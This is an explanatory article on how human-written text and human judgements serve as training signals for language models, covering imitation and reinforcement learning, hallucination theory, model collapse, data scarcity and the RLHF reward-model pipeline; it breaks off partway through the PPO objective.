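# Human text and human judgement as training signals for language models, and their limits on outputs that people cannot verify

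## What a training signal is, and where people come into it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model gains its abilities through training rather than line-by-line programming. Developers start with a network of random numbers and repeatedly adjust them so that the output improves by some measure. The training signal is the information that determines the direction of each adjustment.

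People supply much of that information by writing text, which the model learns to imitate, and by judging the model's outputs. Both methods work when somebody knows what a good output is or can recognise one on sight. It is less clear what a model can learn from either about an output whose quality nobody can judge by looking, such as a molecule that might treat a disease.

### Tokens, parameters and gradients

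A language model handles text in tokens, which are usually words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives most of the probability to "Paris". To produce an answer, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a special token that marks the end.

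A neural network produces the probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes such a network as layers of simple connected units, in which every connection has a strength, or weight. These weights make up most of the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. Leading models have more than a trillion parameters, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

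Training works by way of a gradient. Suppose that some number $J$ measures how well the model is doing on a batch of examples. For each parameter, calculus gives the rate at which $J$ would change if that parameter rose a little. The list of all these rates is the gradient, $\nabla J$, and one update moves every parameter a small step in the direction that raises $J$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta \, \nabla J(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

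Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $\eta$ for the step size. The procedure then repeats with the next batch. Only $J$ determines the direction of each step, so no update will favour a quality of the output that doesn't affect $J$, unless that quality happens to occur alongside something that does.

### Imitating a target and raising a reward

Developers build $J$ in two main ways. In imitation, somebody supplies a target text, and $J$ rises as the model gives that text a higher probability. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the output itself and receives a numerical reward, which developers train it to increase.

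The vocabulary of reinforcement learning predates language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat observes the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. The rule that links temperatures to heater settings is called the policy. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, the updates favour choices that earned reward, and the policy gets better at keeping the room near the target. With a language model, the model is the policy, the prompt replaces the temperature, and a whole response counts as one action with one reward.

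The two kinds of update look alike on paper. For a prompt $x$, imitation of a target $y^*$ moves the parameters along

$$\nabla \log P_\theta(y^* \mid x),$$

the direction that makes the target more probable. The simplest form of reinforcement learning draws an output $y$ from the model and moves along

$$r(x, y)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(y \mid x),$$

the same kind of direction, multiplied by the reward $r$. Imitation therefore needs someone who can produce a good answer, while a reward needs only someone, or something, that can score an answer.

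To illustrate the second rule, suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, and the model makes four attempts, which end in 12, 15, 15 and 9. The rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 0. A common refinement, which Thinking Machines used in its experiments, subtracts the group's average reward, here 0.5, from each reward. The two right attempts then have multipliers of +0.5 and the two wrong ones −0.5, so the update makes the text of the right attempts more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable. The model learns only from differences in reward between outputs it actually produces. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every multiplier is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if the checker is broken and passes everything.

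Imitation also provides far more information per piece of text than a reward does. Each token of a target text corrects the model slightly, whereas a reward arrives once, at the end of an attempt that can run to tens of thousands of tokens, as a post from the Dwarkesh Podcast points out. Thinking Machines gives a rough measure of the difference from an experiment that trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. If every attempt yields one bit (right or wrong), the whole run provided 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The one-bit figure is an assumption, and a little information can change a model's behaviour a good deal, but 40 kilobytes is too little to account for what a model knows of chemistry or French.

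### The order of training

Developers apply these methods in a fairly settled order, and the bulk of the knowledge comes first.

Pretraining starts from random parameters. The model learns to predict the next token in a corpus of text, which for leading models contains tens of trillions of tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to specific, practical applications. A base model does little more than continue text. In Lambert's example, it might follow the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because the text could plausibly be a list of questions.

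In the next stage, called supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, which are example answers to prompts. After this stage, the model answers "Paris". The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that the objective has the same form as in pretraining, except that it is computed only on the response tokens.

Reinforcement learning is usually the last stage of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from human judgements, usually through a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an output. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the output, and the result is the reward.

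InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, is the classic case. According to Lambert, such a recipe began with about 10,000 demonstrations, mostly written by people. OpenAI then collected human comparisons of outputs on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Later recipes have more stages and fewer human writers. For Tülu 3 (2024), the Allen Institute for AI trained on about a million demonstrations, mostly generated by other models such as GPT-4o, then on about a million preference pairs, and then ran RLVR on roughly 10,000 prompts. Stages can also repeat. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, went through large-scale reinforcement learning, then another round of imitation on about 800,000 examples, then more reinforcement learning.

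Researchers disagree about how much the later stages add. Lambert has defended what he calls the elicitation view, that these stages mostly draw out abilities the base model already has. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid the later stages without changing most of pretraining. But he thinks the view fits light recipes better than the heavy ones used for frontier models. DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model, and that share has been growing since.

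### Where people come in, and what else can supply a signal

People write the text used in the first two stages. Most writers of corpus text were addressing other readers, to explain a theorem, report an experiment or argue with a stranger, whereas people who write demonstrations do so specifically for the model. Models now do much of the work of writing demonstrations. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a custom dataset that combines human-written prompts with instructions from stronger "teacher" models. The teachers learned from human text too, so the new model still learns from it indirectly.

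People act as judges in RLHF. They compare two answers or grade one, and training pushes the model towards answers they rate higher. People also influence training in smaller ways, by filtering the corpus and choosing which prompts to train on.

A training signal can also come from an automatic check, such as an answer key, a set of software tests or a proof checker. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal mathematics, started from around a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. Another possible source is a physical test, in which somebody carries out what the model proposed and measures what happens.

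The reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton classify feedback by whether it comes before or after the result, rather than by whether it comes from a person or a machine. An expert who reads a cake recipe and rates it is giving what they call a prejudgement. A person who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty is giving a "grounded" reward, because the report measures a consequence of the recipe.

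Four tasks show how unevenly these sources are available.

- The first task is a contest mathematics problem with a whole number as its answer. A program can tell a good output from a bad one by comparing the model's number with the answer key.
- In the second, a software fix, the model gets a bug report and changes the code. A test suite can tell whether the bug is gone, at least in the cases that the tests cover.
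- Next comes advice to a patient who describes symptoms and asks what to do. A doctor can tell sound advice from unsound by reading it, but only the patient's later health can show whether it helped.
- Last is a proposed drug molecule, meant to act on a particular protein in the body. Only physical tests can tell, from assays (laboratory tests that each measure one property, such as how strongly the molecule binds the protein) to trials in patients.

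The advice to the patient is a difficult middle case. Developers can turn a doctor's standards into a rubric, a list of weighted criteria whose scores add up to a reward, as Shan and Shao (2026) describe in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. But the doctor wrote those standards before seeing how the patient fared.

### The argument against human signals

The drug molecule suggests a general argument, which would set a limit on what people can teach a model by either route.

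1. Text records what people know or believe.
2. Judgement rewards what judges can recognise.
3. Some outputs have a worth that is neither known nor recognisable.
4. So neither source carries signal about them.

Silver and Sutton come close to this in print. On the first premise, they say that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond current human understanding, so existing human data cannot capture them. They add that imitation passes on mistakes along with knowledge. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. On the second, they write that relying on prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the model cannot discover strategies that the human rater underappreciates. Physics World reported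 that Silver repeated the first point at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, saying that providing the knowledge humans already have "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI".

Their claim is more careful than line 4, though. They say that imitation "in isolation" has not reached superhuman ability on many important topics and likely cannot. This means the signal is limited, which is different from having no signal at all. Much of their evidence also comes from board games and formal mathematics, where a computer can score every attempt, which isn't possible with drug molecules.

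Whether line 4 follows depends on what "carries signal" means. The update rules suggest that a source carries signal about the worth of a kind of output if training on it tends to make the better outputs more probable relative to the worse ones. By this definition, a judge who cannot recognise a good molecule still provides signal if their scores are, on average, slightly higher for good molecules than for bad ones. A corpus can carry signal about a new molecule without stating that it works, because published measurements of other molecules may contain a pattern that extends to the new one, even if no chemist has noticed it. To rule out both possibilities, the argument needs the further premise that people's text and judgements bear only on what they already know or can recognise.

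The third premise is also imprecise, because "recognisable" does not specify by whom, in how much time or with what tools. A specialist may be able to work through a proof in a week that a reader cannot follow in ten minutes, and running the code may reveal a flaw in a software fix that nobody spots by reading it. For the drug molecule, extra reading time may make very little difference, or it may help an experienced chemist somewhat. The wording of the premises cannot settle this, because it depends on how well experts predict test results.

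## Learning from human-written text

In imitation, training raises the probability that the model gives to a target text. Developers usually write this as a loss, a number that training pushes down. The loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\ell = -\ln P_\theta(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25. The loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If an update raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. A probability of 1 would give a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.01 would give a loss of 4.61, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

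The cross-entropy loss is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token of a corpus. Researchers often report it as perplexity, which is $e$ raised to that loss. A loss of 1.39 nats gives a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

### Why predicting text takes knowledge

The formula has no term for facts or skills, but a model can learn both by lowering its loss. Learning spelling, grammar and common phrases lowers the loss a good deal, and much of what remains comes from tokens that depend on what the text is about. To predict the word after "The capital of France is", the model needs to have the fact stored in its parameters. To predict the digits after "17 × 24 =", it could use a stored answer, but stored answers help only with problems that appear in the corpus, while a procedure for multiplying helps with others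 too. Each update adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, and over trillions of tokens many of these adjustments add up to knowledge or skill.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of chess games. The models saw only lists of moves and the final results, never a board or the rules. They still learned to play well enough to earn a rating against a chess program. In those games, a model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

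Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations uses the same loss. If a patient describes chest pain and a doctor's demonstration begins "Call an ambulance", training makes that opening more probable after similar prompts. The base model has usually been trained on plenty of medical text, so a few thousand demonstrations can be enough to teach it which kind of text the developers want. But the loss doesn't measure whether the patient recovered, and the model learns mistakes in the demonstrations as readily as good advice.

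### What people write and what is true

The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often writers continue a text in each way. For example, suppose that 70 per cent of writers continue "If you smash a mirror, you will" with seven years of bad luck, and 30 per cent with sweeping up the glass. A model that matches these shares has an average loss of 0.61 nats on the choice. A model that puts 10 per cent on the superstition and 90 per cent on the glass is closer to the truth, but its average loss is 1.64 nats, so training would push it towards the superstition.

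In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are probable given the training text. They wrote 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a misconception, on subjects from health to law, and tested the models of the time on them. The best performer, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, against 94 per cent for a person with internet access, even though "I don't know" counted as truthful. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

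The test made the models look worse than ordinary questions would have, because Lin and colleagues built more than half of the set by discarding questions that GPT-3 consistently got right. Larger models did better than smaller ones on control questions that had the same form but did not touch on misconceptions, so odd phrasing is unlikely to have caused the result.

The scores are out of date, since later training stages have reduced errors of this kind. The true answers were mostly available in public sources such as Wikipedia, and GPT-3's truthfulness changed significantly with the prompt. The model had therefore learned something about both the misconceptions and the facts from its corpus, but the loss did not favour the facts where the misconceptions were more common.

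A corpus without any errors would not fix this completely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains statistically why a model trained on true statements would still produce false ones, which the field calls hallucinations. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

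Their proof goes through an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that produced only valid statements, with roughly the right probabilities, would also sort well. So a model that sorts badly must produce errors, and Kalai and colleagues show that, apart from some correction terms that are often small,

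$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate},$$

where the misclassification rate comes from a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can sort correct spellings from wrong ones even for words it has rarely seen. Birthdays follow no pattern. If somebody's birthday is missing from the corpus, the model has no way to tell it from the 364 other dates.

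The theory also gives a rough minimum for how often this happens. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to find many more.

The result applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. The pretraining loss tends to produce such models. A program could avoid false statements by looking up answers in a database and otherwise replying "I don't know", but it would predict text very poorly. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist in finished chatbots partly because of how developers test them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers simply as right or wrong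 and give no points for "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost nine, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90 per cent confident.

An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, shows how little the loss has to do with truth. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a "fact" in that framework is any statement that belongs to the range of documents from which the corpus comes. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it can produce a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if that statement is a new and correct discovery.

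### What the written record leaves out

Much of what a chemist would like to know about a drug molecule has never appeared in public text, for several reasons.

Researchers publish their failures less often than their successes. Suppose that 100 laboratories try a type of reaction, that it works in ten of them, and that they publish eight of the ten successes but only nine of the 90 failures. Eight of the 17 published reports, or 47 per cent, then describe successes, although the true rate is 10 per cent. A model with the lowest possible loss on these reports would assign success a probability of 47 per cent, because the loss measures how closely its predictions match what people wrote.

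Know-how is missing from training text because people rarely need to write it down. An experienced chemist may recognise from the look of a mixture that a reaction has gone wrong, and teach this to a student in person at the bench. Companies also write a great deal that they never publish, such as records of abandoned drug projects. In both cases somebody has the knowledge, so developers could in principle pay people to write it down or buy access to the files.

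A language model can't learn a result from human-written text if nobody has obtained that result yet. If no one has made a certain molecule, no document contains a measurement of how strongly it binds its target, so a larger corpus won't help.

The argument's first premise, that text records what people know or believe, is therefore only roughly right. Text leaves out a lot of what people know. It can also contain more than anyone knows, when published measurements show a pattern that no reader has noticed.

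How far such a pattern extends depends on the subject. Kalai and colleagues contrast spellings, which follow patterns a model can learn, with birthdays, which are arbitrary. The binding strength of a new molecule is somewhere in between. Similar molecules often behave alike, which gives a model some basis for extrapolating, but a small change in structure can eliminate binding. Researchers can measure how much a model has learned by asking it to predict unpublished results.

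### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

The chess experiment is direct evidence that a model trained only to write what people would write can sometimes do better than they do.

Zhang and colleagues took about a billion games from the public database of the chess website Lichess and trained three models, each only on games by players rated up to a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. They rated each model by its results in 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and all three reached about 1500. This is a large gain for the model trained on players rated up to 1000, since by the usual rating formula a player who is 500 points stronger can expect to score about 95 per cent against the weaker one. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 was no better than the best of those players.

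The gain depends on a setting called the temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours probable tokens when it draws from the model. At temperature 1, it follows the model's probabilities exactly. Near 0, it almost always takes the most probable token. If every player in a given position finds the best move 40 per cent of the time and plays each of six bad moves 10 per cent of the time, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 does the same. Near temperature 0, it almost always plays the best move, because that move is more common than any single mistake.

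| Temperature | Chance of the best move | Chance of each bad move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 4.5% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Low temperature therefore works like a majority vote among the players, which cancels out their individual errors. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their idealised setting a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat the best player it imitates, because its expected score is the average of the players' expected scores. In the experiments, the gains at low temperature came mostly from a few positions where a blunder would have badly hurt the player's chances of winning. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23 to 30 per cent.

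A vote helps only if the voters make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why the third model did not improve. They say, roughly, that a 1000-rated player can be thought of as a noisy version of a 1500-rated one, but that a 1500-rated player is not a noisy version of a 2000-rated one. Their measurements fit this explanation, since the moves in the weakest group's games were the most varied. The paper also shows that a model can beat all its sources if each is good at something different. A chatbot is probably closer to this case, since its corpus contains the work of chemists, lawyers and translators.

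When most people make the same mistake, a low temperature makes the model repeat it more often than they do. In the mirror example, 70 per cent of writers continue with the superstition, so at a temperature near 0 the model would repeat it almost every time. Lin and colleagues ran their main test at temperature zero, the kind of setting that made the chess models stronger.

How well voting can predict a fact that nobody has measured depends partly on whether the voters' errors are independent. Suppose that 101 chemists each guess whether a molecule will bind, that each is right 55 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority will then be right about 84 per cent of the time. Text can therefore carry some signal about unknown results, and a model could in principle extract a useful prediction from many weak opinions. But chemists read the same papers and learn the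 same rules of thumb, so their errors are far from independent. If all 101 guess by the same rule, the majority is still right only 55 per cent of the time, and the vote does not identify which molecules are exceptions to the rule. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar limit, writing that their results give no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise.

### How much human text is left

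Developers already pretrain leading models on tens of trillions of tokens, and people write new text at a limited rate. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated when the supply would run out. They started with Google's index, which holds about 250 billion pages with some 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Their median estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, was 510 trillion. They judged that 10 to 40 per cent of this text was good enough to train on, and that training on it repeatedly could increase the effective supply up to fivefold.

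The research organisation Epoch AI estimated the effective stock of human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest training sets at the time held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in about four years. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the stock would be fully used between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

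That window has now begun, and researchers still rely on the same estimate; *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, cites it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) puts the growth of web text at 3 per cent a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. The figure of 300 trillion also overstates the remaining stock because it counts repeated text. The number of distinct usable tokens would be 10 to 40 per cent of 510 trillion, or roughly 50 to 200 trillion, and a corpus of tens of trillions is already a good part of that. Some kinds of text are scarcer still, including good code, mathematics, medical data and languages other than English, according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025).

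Public statements from the industry are more dramatic but less exact. WBUR's *What happens when you train your AI on AI-generated data?* (2025) reported that AI companies say they are running out of high-quality data. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, went further, claiming that training had exhausted "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge", according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. He gave no figures in the reported remarks. His phrase also wrongly equates public text with human knowledge, which includes unpublished failures and laboratory know-how that public text leaves out.

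One response is to get more out of the same text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which up to four passes over a corpus were nearly as good as new text, after which the benefit faded quickly. Researchers have extended the benefit beyond four passes by penalising large parameter values, which discourages a model from memorising its corpus, and by combining the predictions of several models. These methods make better use of the facts and patterns in the text, but they don't supply measurements that the text lacks.

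### Text written by models

The other response is to let models write the text. Some model-written text gets into training data whether developers want it or not. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026), a post on a blog devoted to the harms of AI, reports a Pew finding that more than a third of web pages published since the launch of ChatGPT show signs of AI authorship. These signs don't prove that a model wrote a given page. Developers can't simply remove these pages because, as *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) points out, nobody can be certain where an individual text came from.

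Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each generation of models learns from the text of the one before. They fine-tuned a small language model from Meta, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. The resulting model generated a dataset of the same size, the next model trained on that, and so on. Over the generations, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28, an increase in loss of about a third of a nat per token. The later models also produced strange text that the original model would never have written. Shumailov and colleagues call this process model collapse.

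When models train on text written by other models, rare information disappears first. Suppose that one document in a thousand mentions a certain side effect of a drug, and that a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If it writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the side effect. A model that trains only on those documents cannot learn about it, nor can any of its successors. Facts that appear only once in a corpus are most at risk, and base models already tend to get these wrong.

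In this set-up, each new dataset completely replaces the old one, which is not what developers do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. The loss on held-out stories rose steadily when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

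Gerstgrasser and colleagues got much the same result with a model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules. With a model that generates pictures of faces, accumulating the data only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses still disappeared. Dohmatob and colleagues had already shown that the error of a simple linear model grows without limit when each round of generated data replaces the previous data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended the argument and proved that the error stays below a fixed bound when the data accumulates.

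These experiments are small, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories. They show that keeping the original data can prevent a runaway decline, but not that synthetic text is harmless. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites another theoretical result by Dohmatob and colleagues, in which as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This need not contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. The same overview notes that researchers have used "collapse" for several different failures.

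Developers also use synthetic text on purpose. Infobae's *Elon Musk advierte sobre el límite de datos disponibles* (2026) lists Microsoft's Phi-4, Google's Gemma models, Meta's Llama series and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as models trained partly on it. These models are older, but they show that a model can be trained partly on synthetic data without being ruined. One reason to use synthetic data is price. According to Infobae, the company Writer trained its Palmyra X 004 almost entirely on synthetic sources for about $700,000, compared with an estimated $4.6 million for a similar model trained on real data.

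Synthetic text can be useful even though it contains no new observations. A model can restate a rare fact in several ways, which makes it easier for the next model to learn, or work out unwritten consequences of known facts. Because it can also repeat false claims in several ways, the benefit depends on selection. *Learning from Synthetic Data* reports earlier findings that careful curation can reduce the risk of collapse or even make synthetic data beneficial. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) found that filtering out poor synthetic medical images kept models more stable, even when real images made up only a quarter of the data. That study measured success by how closely the generated images resembled real ones, which does not establish whether a statement about a patient is true.

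A filter can improve a set of texts only if it accepts good ones more often than bad ones. Say a model writes 1,000 solutions, 100 of them right, and a filter accepts 90 of the right ones. The proportion of accepted solutions that are right then depends on the filter's false positive rate, the share of wrong solutions it accepts.

| False positive rate | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are right |
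|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 91% |
| 50% | 450 | 17% |
| 90% | 810 | 10% |

In the last row, the filter removes a tenth of the text without improving what remains. For contest mathematics, an answer key can keep the false positive rate low. Musk raised the problem of cases without an answer key when he asked how anyone could know whether a model had "hallucinated the answer or it's a real answer". If the 1,000 texts were claims about how strongly new molecules bind a protein, a filter that checked only for clear writing and agreement with the literature might do little better than the one in the last row. To do much better, it would need laboratory measurements or a judge who could predict them.

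## Learning from human judgements

Imitation needs a person who can produce the desired output, and for some tasks nobody can. For example, no person can demonstrate how a simulated robot with many joints and a non-human shape should move, but almost anyone can watch two of its attempts at a backflip and pick the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method based on people's ability to judge behaviour they cannot demonstrate.

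Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the robot's reward. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach the backflip, for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand. With at most five hours of human feedback per task, the method also learned most of a set of standard robot tasks and Atari games. On some, it did better than training on the built-in reward.

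Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than scores in some tasks, and the comparisons were just as useful for training. Lambert similarly says the method succeeded with language models because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But a comparison establishes only that the winning answer is better than the others shown, and all of them may be wrong.

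Comparisons also correct some faults of imitation. The imitation loss penalises a made-up fact much as it penalises a harmless choice between synonyms, and it rewards misconceptions that are common in the corpus. A judge who knows the truth can reject a false answer even when many people repeat it.

### From Reddit summaries to InstructGPT

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. In an earlier project, the paid judges (labellers) had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. This time the researchers therefore gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77 per cent of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73 per cent.

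The project collected 64,832 comparisons and used them to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred this model's summaries to those that Reddit users had written for their own posts 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate such summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Part of the gain came from length, because models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. Among the 6.7-billion-parameter models, length explained about a third of the gap between those trained on feedback and those trained by imitation. The researchers couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so the result doesn't show that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than demonstrations.

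Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the approach from summaries to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models, producing InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test. The demonstration data covered about 13,000 prompts. For each of the 33,000 prompts in the comparison set, labellers ranked between four and nine outputs. Ranking four outputs gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the set held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The prompts for reinforcement learning needed no human labels.

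The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6 per cent of comparisons. A separate group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed on 77.3 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model learns only the preferences of the people who trained it. They split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6 per cent of the new group's choices, against 72.4 per cent for the groups they were trained on.

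Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour. InstructGPT also invented information about half as often (21 per cent against 41) in tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text. The final training of the largest model took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

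Ouyang and colleagues describe whose preferences the model learned. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and only one of them judged most comparisons, to limit costs. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts for the rankings. The instructions affected the model's answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. The researchers suspected that this came partly from telling labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims.

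### From comparisons to a score

The pipeline starts with a model already trained on demonstrations. Developers sample several outputs from it for each prompt, and labellers compare them. According to Lambert, the outputs should come from the model in training or a closely related one, because models produce different kinds of text and a reward model works best on the kind it was trained on.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a copy of the fine-tuned model and replace its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. This number is the score $r(x, y)$ for output $y$ to prompt $x$. The labellers never supply such numbers, so training has to infer them from choices. It does this with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which gives the probability that a judge prefers output A to output B:

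$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73 per cent. If the labeller preferred A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller preferred B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training lowers the average loss by raising the scores of preferred outputs and lowering those of rejected ones. It makes larger corrections where the prediction was further off.

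The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73 per cent, so developers can choose any zero point. OpenAI set it so that the labellers' demonstrations scored 0 on average. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to chess ratings, where the difference in points also predicts each player's chance of winning. A reward difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 chess rating points.

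The size of a gap reflects how consistently judges prefer one output, not how much better it is. If all judges notice that one answer has a spelling mistake, the gap can be large. If judges split evenly between two drug molecules, the best-fitting gap is zero, even if one would cure a disease and the other would do nothing.

People also make mistakes on easy comparisons, to which the plain formula assigns almost no probability. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the judge answers at random. For a pair whose scores differ by 6, this assumption reduces the loss from a single mistake from about 6 to about 3, so careless clicks distort the scores less.

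A reward model trained this way can learn fairly fine distinctions. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits. Their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 83 per cent of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 84 per cent of the time. The model did much worse than people when the edit made the summary shorter. Doubling the number of training comparisons improved its accuracy on new comparisons by only about 1.1 percentage points.

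### Raising the score while staying close to the start

In the last step, the policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the expected score. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this. The full objective also contains a penalty for moving away from the starting model, whose probabilities appear here as $P_{\text{ref}}$:

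$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}\left[\, r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

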